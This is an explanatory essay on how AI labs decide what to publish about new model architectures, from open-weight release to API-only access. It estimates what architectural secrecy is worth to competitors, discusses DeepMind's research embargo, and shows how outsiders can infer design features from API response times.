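# What an AI lab publishes about a new model architecture: open release, partial disclosure and API-only access

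## The internals of a model and the ways to release them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The organisations that train the most capable models are called labs. Their customers see only a chat window or programming interface, but the labs also hold the model's internals: the network's design, the numbers it learned in training, the data and code that produced those numbers, and the engineering techniques that keep running costs down. A lab may publish all of these, some of them, or none.

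Labs vary widely in how much they disclose about a model's architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives the number of layers, the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and an account of how the network handles long inputs. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4 was a "Transformer-style" model and declined to give much more detail. The choice of how much to disclose matters most when the architecture is new, because outsiders then have no published design to refer to. An architecture is new when the operations a network applies, their order, or the flow of information between them differ from what others already use.

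### How a transformer writes the next token

Eight researchers working at Google introduced the transformer architecture in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and most large language models still descend from it. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The paper's base model used 512 numbers per token. The list also carries information about the token's position. It is called the token's hidden state, and the rest of the network works on it.

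The hidden state passes through a stack of layers (40 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. The layer adds each result to the hidden state, which preserves earlier information.

Attention works as follows. From each hidden state the layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which yields one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

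$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that learning becomes very slow. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so servers store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and much recent design work aims to shrink it.

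A "new architecture" today usually means a transformer with some of these parts changed:

- A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks in a layer and a small router that sends each token to a few of them, so that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 8 billion per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes.
- Sparse attention computes the weighted sum over a selection of earlier tokens.
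- Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size, usually in most layers and not all; in the Qwen design that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes, a quarter of the layers keep a full cache.
- Looped layers pass the hidden state through the same layers more than once, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that, in Raschka's account, runs 22 layers twice and so gets the computation of 44 layers from the weights of 22.
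- Text diffusion abandons left-to-right writing and refines a whole sequence in parallel over a handful of steps, as The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* explains.

### What there is to publish

Outsiders want a model's internals for different reasons. A rival lab wants to build a better or cheaper product, a replicator wants to check a claimed result by reproducing it, and an auditor wants to know whether the model is safe and lawful. The table shows what each could do with each item.

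| Internal | A rival could | A replicator could | An auditor could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | Build the same design, or graft one part onto an existing model | Write code for the same network, then train it from scratch | Work out how much computation can happen before readable text appears |
| Sizes and settings (layers, widths, learning rate) | Estimate the model's running costs and skip some tuning | Match the original run instead of guessing | Estimate how much computation the training took |
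| Weights | Run, adapt and sell the model, licence permitting | Re-test the published scores | Inspect hidden states, and retrain the model to look for concealed abilities |
| Training code and recipe | Carry the methods over to its own next model | Rerun the training, given data and hardware | See which behaviour the lab rewarded |
| Data, or a full description of it | Improve its own mix of data | Train on the same material | Search for test questions, private records or unlawful content |
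| Ablation results (tests that remove or change one part at a time) | Adopt what helped and skip the dead ends | Check each part's effect separately, often on a small model | Judge whether a gain really comes from the new design |
| Serving optimisations | Cut its own cost per token | Check claims about speed and price | Check whether shortcuts in serving change the behaviour that testers saw |

A lab that publishes usable weights also publishes the architecture, because the weights can't be used without code that specifies where each one goes. A lab can also describe its design in full without releasing the weights. When the weights are open, people can use them to settle disputes about the design. Press reports in 2026 said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers, and Raschka pointed out that anyone could check this if the weights were open.

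The more detailed a description is, the more it gives away. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) even reports that the lab replaced a small function in the router, the sigmoid, with the square root of the softplus function. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes how competitors use this kind of detail. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and within months Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on its architecture and scaled it up to a trillion parameters. Moonshot did not have to search for an architecture, but it still had to invent a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) because training became unstable at the larger size. In February 2026, Zhipu AI built DeepSeek's sparse attention into GLM-5.

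Ablation results may save a competitor more experiments than anything else in a paper. Vaswani and colleagues varied their translation model one choice at a time and scored each version in BLEU points, which measure overlap with human translations. With a single attention head, the model scored 0.9 points below the best setting, and 32 heads also did slightly worse than eight. Replacing the fixed position signal with a learned one made almost no difference. A reader can learn from these results, without training anything, that the number of heads needs more care than the choice between these position signals. Negative results are useful in the same way. Nanbeige's developers reported that sharing one KV cache between the two passes halved the cache size but made the model worse, which gives the next team to build a looped model a reason to try something else first.

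*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts components more coarsely, by their most direct use: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (documentation of the data, evaluation results), and components that help them replicate it (training code, settings, a technical paper). The groups overlap, because nobody can replicate a model exactly without its original training data, which Solaiman places under risk analysis. Labs may withhold risk-analysis material because of intellectual property, consent or privacy, and replication material because of competition, intellectual property or fear of misuse.

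A complete release is rare. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a ranking scheme from the Linux Foundation, calls for datasets, processing code, training and inference code, evaluation code and documentation, and criticizes the norm of releasing only an architecture and final weights. Among the 14 companies scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training data was the area with the least disclosure, as it had been in 2023 and 2024. A lab with open weights may still withhold other information. DeepSeek publishes its designs down to the router function, but it scored 44% on training computation, third behind IBM and Writer, the only companies above 50%.

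### From fully closed to fully open

Releases also differ in how outsiders access the model. Solaiman's gradient has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, uses a finer scale.

| Level in the 2026 report | What outsiders can do | Example | Nearest level in Solaiman |
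|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Fully closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Hosted |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | API |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the lab's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | API |
| Open-weight | Download and run the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Downloadable |
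| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Fully open |
| Fully open | All of this, without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI), in Solaiman's classification | Fully open |

Solaiman classed BLOOM, which an international research community built in the open, as fully open because its makers released its components. Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower on their newer scale because its licence restricts use. The newer scale also omits staged release, reasonably, since staged release is a timetable that a lab can apply to any of the other levels.

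Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier and makes misuse harder to control. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious activity, limit the number of requests and revoke accounts. Bengio and colleagues note that once people can download the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the lab can't recall the copies or ensure that anyone installs a fix. A lab that keeps the weights private can still release them later, but it can't undo a release. It may also lose control of the timing. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

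Both scales rank access to the model, its data and its code, but neither has a separate place for the written description of the model's design. A lab that offers only API access gets the same rank whether it publishes a detailed paper about its architecture or nothing at all. Anyone deciding how to release a new architecture therefore has to decide separately how much access to give and how much of the design to describe.

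### Why open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open source" for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share without asking permission. To make this possible, its definition for AI requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights released without the code and data information do not qualify, although journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source".

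Most open-weight models are not open source, because their developers keep the training code and datasets private. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes DeepSeek's models as open weights even though their MIT licence lets people modify and sell what they download. His examples of open source are projects such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, which also publish their data and training code. NVIDIA's Nemotron falls in between, because much of its data is public but not all.

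Other open-weight models also have licences too restrictive to count as open. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Llama 4's licence requires developers to display "Built with Llama". Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms.

People disagree about whether open source AI should require releasing the training data. The Open Source Initiative asks for a full description of the data and a list of any that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and accepts that a developer may be unable to share the rest. It argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not equivalent to source code, since practitioners do not necessarily need it to modify a trained model. This argument holds for someone adapting a model but is much weaker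 for someone replicating it, who needs the same data to repeat the training run. The Model Openness Framework accordingly calls for the datasets to be released. How legislators define open source also affects which rules a lab must follow.

### The transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-4

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) disclosed nearly everything about the transformer. It gave the equations, layer sizes, optimiser settings, ablations and a link to the code. The models were trained on public translation datasets, and the largest took three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A university group could repeat the experiments, and labs that now compete with Google have built on the architecture.

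OpenAI broke with that habit in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version but held back the full weights, the dataset and the training code, citing the risk that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that OpenAI's monitoring of public forums had found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, and cautioned that state-backed groups are harder to observe. Meanwhile, students in Munich and at Brown University had replicated the model, and the Brown group had published its version. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that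 withholding the rest of GPT-2 could no longer stop a motivated group, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version. That lesson depends on cost, since students could afford to train GPT-2 but leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Staged release did not catch on. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, labs settled on releasing models after adding safeguards, until Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Both staged release and Anthropic's restriction concerned who could use a model.

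GPT-4 set a precedent for withholding a model's design. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI stated that the model was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details on architecture, size, hardware, training computation, data or method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which details it was withholding for competitive reasons and which for safety. One graph in the report shows how accurately OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with far less computation, but the horizontal axis sets GPT-4's own computation to 1, so readers can't tell how much was used. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with additional third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

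## What secrecy is worth against competitors

OpenAI gave competition as one reason for not describing GPT-4's design, but didn't say how much the secrecy was worth. A rough estimate requires knowing how much computation the design saves, how much rivals spend on computation, and how long secrecy keeps them from using the design.

A lab that invents a more efficient architecture saves the same amount on computing whether or not it publishes it. Secrecy affects only its rivals, who keep paying for a less efficient design until they learn about the better one or find something as good.

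### A formula for what rivals forgo

Suppose a new architecture has a compute multiplier of *m*, so that it reaches a given performance with 1/*m* of the computation. Rivals together spend *S* dollars a year on computation that the design would affect. With the design they could get the same results for *S*/*m*, so each year without it they forgo a saving of *S* − *S*/*m*. If secrecy delays them by an extra *T* years, they forgo in total

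$$S\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)T$$

The factor in brackets is the fraction of computation saved. *SMELT* (2026), a paper on looped transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, calls this the "compute efficiency gain". It calculates the gain by comparing the computing budgets at which the old and new designs reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose *m* is 1.25, rivals spend $4 billion a year on affected computation, and secrecy delays them by half a year. The design would save them a fifth of that spending, or $800 million a year, so the delay would cost them $400 million. The table keeps spending at $4 billion and varies *m* and the length of the delay.

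| Compute multiplier | 1 month's delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | $16 million | $48 million | $95 million | $190 million |
| 1.2 | $56 million | $167 million | $333 million | $667 million |
| 1.25 | $67 million | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| 2 | $167 million | $500 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 10 | $300 million | $900 million | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

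Doubling the delay doubles the secret's value, but the value levels off as the multiplier *m* rises, because rivals can't save more than they spend. Raising *m* from 1.05 to 1.25 makes the secret about four times as valuable, while raising it from 2 to 10 less than doubles the value. An error in estimating *m* therefore matters a great deal for the modest improvements that labs find most often.

*T* covers only the extra delay that secrecy causes, so it is easy to overstate. Rivals need time to adopt even a published design. If they would take eight months to put a published design into a model, and fourteen months to find out about a secret one and do the same, *T* is six months. If they would have discovered the design themselves before the lab's paper came out, *T* is zero.

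*S* needs similar care, because a technique that helps only with long inputs affects only part of a rival's computing bill, and some rivals may have built their systems in ways that make it hard to adopt. Rivals also learn of a technique at different times, so a more careful estimate would apply the formula to each rival separately and add up the results. For a secret that lasts several years, it would also allow for growth in spending, which makes the later months worth more than the early ones.

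### Why the lab gains less than rivals lose

In the illustration, rivals pay the $400 million to chip makers, data centres and power companies for computation that a better design would have made unnecessary. The lab receives none of it, and profits only if its rivals' extra costs bring it more customers or let it charge higher prices.

In practice, the handicap probably leaves rivals with weaker models rather than higher bills. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that companies spend everything they save through efficiency on training smarter models. A rival with a fixed budget that lacks the design ends up with a less capable model than it could have had. To make up the difference with the old design, it would have to buy (*m* − 1)*S* of extra computation a year. In the illustration that comes to $500 million over six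 months, which is roughly what the formula gives. The two results diverge for large multipliers. At *m* = 10 the formula gives $1.8 billion and the fixed-budget version gives $18 billion, far more than these rivals would spend.

A weaker rival model helps the lab only to the extent that customers choose the lab's model instead. Some won't notice the difference. Others will notice but move to a third company, or stay because they have already built software around the rival's model. If a quarter of the rivals' loss ended up as extra profit for the lab, the secret in the illustration would be worth $100 million.

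The burden of keeping a secret reduces its value to the lab. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for technical ideas. The lower two consist mostly of ordinary good security practice. The upper two include isolated facilities, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Measures like these slow the lab's research, because colleagues who can't talk freely can't easily improve each other's work. Secrecy may also make recruitment harder.

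The lab could gain more than the formula suggests if most customers choose whichever model is best, even by a small margin. A small advantage in efficiency could then bring in a large amount of revenue, which the formula leaves out because it includes only the price of computation. A lab that believes its market works this way needs evidence about its customers, because a better estimate of *m* won't settle the question.

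### How large compute multipliers are

Amodei's essay gives rough sizes for *m*. He writes that every leading AI company regularly discovers compute multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. These are an insider's impressions, published without measurements. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's savings were a normal part of the industry's progress, and his argument is stronger if such discoveries are common.

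Published measurements of single architecture changes mostly fall near the lower end of his range. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives the unweighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs. In *Attention Residuals* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Moonshot AI, each layer sets its own weights on those outputs. The more efficient version of this design matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation, the same multiplier as in the illustration. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), a standard mixture-of-experts transformer needed 1.13 to 1.29 times as much computation as the new design to reach the same loss, with no trend across the four model sizes tested.

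Labs get larger efficiency gains by combining changes. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That gain reflects Attention Residuals together with a new attention mechanism, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes. Moonshot had already published Attention Residuals and the attention mechanism, so a rival that had read those papers would miss only the gain from the remaining changes.

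Even a lab that has all of its own data can find *m* hard to measure. The start-up Reflection AI explains its method in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trains a series of models with the standard design, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and fits a curve that relates loss to computation:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. Reflection then trains models with the proposed change and uses the curve to find how much computation the standard design would need to reach the same loss. The multiplier is that amount divided by the computation actually used. Reflection found that random variation between runs could hide any effect smaller than 5%, and it learned little from models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. With that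 much variation, a lab can't be sure that a design with a multiplier of 1.04 is an improvement, or that it is worth keeping secret.

A multiplier of this kind also counts arithmetic operations, while rivals pay for hardware and time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a simple implementation of the full Attention Residuals design would have tripled the intermediate results kept in memory during training. The team adopted the economical version and recomputed some of those results to avoid the extra memory. A rival that copies a design must also do this kind of engineering, so it saves less than the multiplier suggests.

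Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much past inventions had contributed by replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most single replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, the type of network common before the transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A secret design is therefore worth less against rivals who already have other good techniques, because those techniques already provide part of the same gain.

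Two changes stood out because their value grew with the amount of computation. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much as an early transformer. That is a long extrapolation, since their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and they warn that the result is sensitive to the slope they fitted for LSTMs. The other change was a better balance between model size and training data, a training rule rather than an architecture, which DeepMind published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla. Together the two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

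If they are right, *m* is higher for a rival with a larger computing budget, so that rival forgoes more without the architecture, even as a share of its spending. The lab may also underestimate a new architecture that it has tested only on small models. More recently, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found multipliers that rise with scale for models that grow during training and for models that reuse their layers, as looped transformers do. A lab with a looped design should therefore be wary of using one value of *m* for all its rivals.

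Architecture is also only one source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public model recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better recipes, which include architecture, optimisers and other settings, made training 3.7 times as efficient over that period, or a factor of 1.24 a year. Better data made it 12 times as efficient over the same period. By that measure, a secret architecture with a multiplier of 1.25 is worth about as much as one year of the field's published improvements to model recipes.

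Patel and Han warn against taking this as proof that model design matters little. Their largest runs used a tiny fraction of the computation behind a leading model, and many design changes exist to keep very large runs stable or to make models cheaper to serve. Their test could not measure either benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that estimates of overall software progress can shift by almost a factor of ten when researchers relax some of the underlying assumptions. A multiplier between 1.1 and 2 is therefore a reasonable starting point for most single changes to an architecture, and a lab that claims more should have tests at several scales to support it.

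### How long a design stays secret

There is much less evidence about *T*, because labs rarely announce when they first used a technique and rivals have no reason to announce when they found out about it.

The central idea of a new architecture is hard to keep secret because it may fit into a few sentences. Weights are easier to protect, since the file can take up hundreds of gigabytes and a lab can keep it on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated leaks through people and weak internal processes as highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. Ideas can leak through conference talks, casual conversation and staff who let something slip. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Attention, the core of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. These are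 expert judgements about what could happen, and the report doesn't count actual leaks.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that researchers occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important proprietary information. He also often hears about one company from friends at another. He estimates that access to one leading company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

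In the illustration, a delay of 2.5 months would cost rivals $167 million. But Shlegeris was estimating the value to safety work of all inside information, including unreleased models and company politics. He considers architecture and algorithms the least important part of it. Judging by his figure, insiders seem to be months, not years, ahead of well-connected outsiders. The figure doesn't measure how long any particular design stays secret.

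Shlegeris's examples show how widely the delay can vary. People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, so further secrecy would have gained DeepMind nothing against those two rivals. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning method by November 2023 and released o1, the first model based on it, in September 2024, which Shlegeris counts as ten months of secrecy. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method, which suggests that even the lab holding a secret may have a poor idea of *T*.

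Releasing a product can shorten the time rivals need to catch up, since they learn that an approach works even if they don't learn how. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1, and Amodei judged that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's work. He thought several companies could do this at the time because the method was new and still cheap to apply. An architecture may be harder to see from the outside than lengthy reasoning before an answer, although outsiders can infer some of its features from how fast the model responds.

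Independent discovery also limits how long a secret keeps its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the period in which an idea remains an advantage its "shelf life", and say it can range from weeks to years. An idea loses its value when someone else finds it or when someone finds a better one. Amodei's claim that every leading company regularly discovers compute multipliers implies that rivals are searching in many of the same places. A lab can expect a long delay before rivals catch up only if they have no particular reason to try the design, or if its advantage appears only at a scale few of them can afford.

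### What the lag of open models measures

A more precise candidate for *T* comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

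Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different method and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

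How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what the tests measure. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using any single number because it doesn't show which capabilities the open models have caught up on.

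Even if this lag were measured perfectly, it would not equal the time a design takes to leak, mainly because a developer can know exactly how a leading model works and still be unable to match it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's computation is about six months behind even if both use identical methods, which is longer than the whole lag Epoch measured.

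GPT-3, for example, took a long time to copy even though *T* was close to zero. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020, so nobody had to wait for the design to leak. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, similar models became much more accessible in May 2022, when OPT-175B was released. The paper ranks acquiring engineering expertise as the second-largest obstacle to obtaining such a model, and discovering algorithmic ideas as a lesser one.

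The lag can also be misleadingly short because developers of open models can train on the outputs of closed ones (distillation). They gain capabilities this way without learning anything about the design that produced them, so, as Shlegeris points out, the capability gap understates how far behind their algorithms are. A rival may also reach the same score with a different architecture. DeepSeek's V3 came close to leading American models on some tasks in late 2024, which Amodei credited to genuine innovations of its own, including better management of the KV cache.

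Finally, Epoch and Mozilla compare released models, but a lab may use a technique internally for months before release. They also compare open developers with closed ones, but a lab that hides its architecture may worry more about other closed labs, which have similar budgets and hire from the same small group of researchers. Estimating *T* would require knowing when a lab first used a design and when each rival first understood it. Until then, a lab estimating a secret's value should try a range of delays, perhaps from zero to a year, and see whether its decision changes.

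### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind has made the most visible change to its publication rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), reported that the company had tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said of the 2017 paper that gave competitors the transformer, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

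DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to do so. It has also said that it still publishes hundreds of papers. Both accounts can be true, because a company could publish hundreds of studies in biology, robotics and mathematics while delaying the few that would help a competitor build a better language model.

The embargo limits *T* in the formula to six months for any paper that DeepMind eventually releases. For a technique like the one in the illustration, it could cost rivals up to $400 million, and less if they learn about the technique sooner. The policy is more modest than permanent secrecy, and it fits the evidence that many ideas don't stay exclusive for long. But the formula doesn't explain all of the rules. Former researchers said that DeepMind was also reluctant to release papers that showed its Gemini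 model in a bad light. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well. Withholding such papers protects reputations or relationships but doesn't deny rivals any computation.

The rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of hiring for these jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Zeki's founder said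 the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and its researchers said the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

The data do not show that the rules caused people to leave. The comparison starts almost two years before the Financial Times reported the new rules, and the published figures don't show whether the decline sped up afterwards. The ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if departures don't increase. Other things changed over the same period. Five current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products.

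The leavers' destinations also count against publication rules as the main cause. In the previous twelve months, 25% of them had gone to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes the architecture of its leading models. Someone who left DeepMind mainly to publish more freely about model design would have little reason to choose either. Even though Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, it hired only three people that year for each one who left, compared with 22 at Anthropic. A proper test would compare departures from teams whose papers DeepMind delayed with departures from similar teams whose papers it didn't delay, before and after the rules changed.

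The figures are more informative about how secrets could reach competitors. Of the people who left DeepMind that year, 60% joined one of three direct competitors, including the 21% who went to Meta. About a fifth of all leavers specialised in language models or systems that combine text with images and other media. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-invented the transformer, moved to OpenAI. Nothing in Zeki's data indicates that he or anyone else passed on confidential designs. But researchers keep what they know when they change employers, and it can help them avoid dead ends even if they reveal no secrets. If an embargo did drive more researchers to competitors, it would shorten the delay it was meant to create.

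## What outsiders can learn through an API

Even customers with API-only access can time a model's responses, compare prices and, on some services, see the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. Researchers have used these clues to work out a few facts about designs that labs had not published.

| Fact about the model | What outsiders can observe | How much they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| How the work of reading a prompt grows with its length | Response times | The shape of the growth, mixed with effects of the provider's servers |
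| Width of the hidden state | Scores for possible next tokens | The exact number for several older models, before providers restricted the scores |
| Whether tokens can draw on later tokens | Faster responses to repeated prompts | A yes or no, if the provider caches prompts |
| Number of layers or parameters | Nothing direct | Rough guesses from width, speed and price |
| Training recipe and ablation results | Nothing direct | Very little |
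| Skills and style | The answers themselves | Enough to train an imitation |

### How long a model takes to read a prompt

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. Some of this work, such as running the feed-forward networks, grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The work of full attention in an ordinary transformer grows faster, since doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the comparisons between tokens. Sparse and linear attention largely avoid this faster growth. The delay before an answer begins, measured at many prompt lengths, is therefore a clue to the kind of attention a model uses.

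In 2026 Epoch AI used this clue to compare models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their prices had prompted the question: OpenAI doubles its input price once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch's researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, asked for a one-word reply with reasoning switched off, and measured the time to the first piece of text. Each prompt contained a new random number near the start, so the servers couldn't reuse stored work on the text after it. The researchers also shuffled the order of the lengths so that a busy spell wouldn't fall mainly on the long prompts. For each model they fitted the curve

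$$\text{time to first token} = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$$

where *x* is the prompt's length in millions of tokens and time is in seconds. The constant α covers fixed delays, β covers work that grows in proportion to length, and γ measures how sharply the curve bends upwards, as full attention would make it do.

| Model | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
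| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |

Terra and Sol show clear curvature, while Sonnet 5 is close to a straight line. Terra's coefficients show what the difference means for a user who adds 10,000 tokens to a prompt. The slope of the curve is β + 2γ*x* seconds per million tokens, and 10,000 tokens is 0.01 million. The extra wait at 100,000 tokens and at one million tokens is therefore

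$$(5.54 + 2 \times 8.03 \times 0.1) \times 0.01 \approx 0.071 \text{ seconds}$$

$$(5.54 + 2 \times 8.03 \times 1) \times 0.01 \approx 0.216 \text{ seconds}$$

The same addition takes three times as long at the greater length. The second figure goes slightly beyond the data, since Terra's longest test prompt had 850,000 tokens. For Sonnet, Epoch's straight-line fit gives 0.129 seconds at any length.

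Someone who measured at only one length could have missed this difference. At 850,000 tokens the fitted curves give almost the same total wait, 11.2 seconds for Terra and 11.5 for Sonnet, but at half that length they give 4.5 seconds for Terra and 6.0 for Sonnet.

Queues on busy servers can only add time, so a few chance delays on long prompts could make a straight line look curved. Epoch refitted the data with two other statistical models that treat part of the wait as this kind of delay, and the contrast between the GPT models and Sonnet remained. The result for Opus 5 is much weaker because its response times were noisier. A straight line fits the Opus data, but the interval for its γ includes Terra's value, so the data don't rule out a curve as strong as Terra's.

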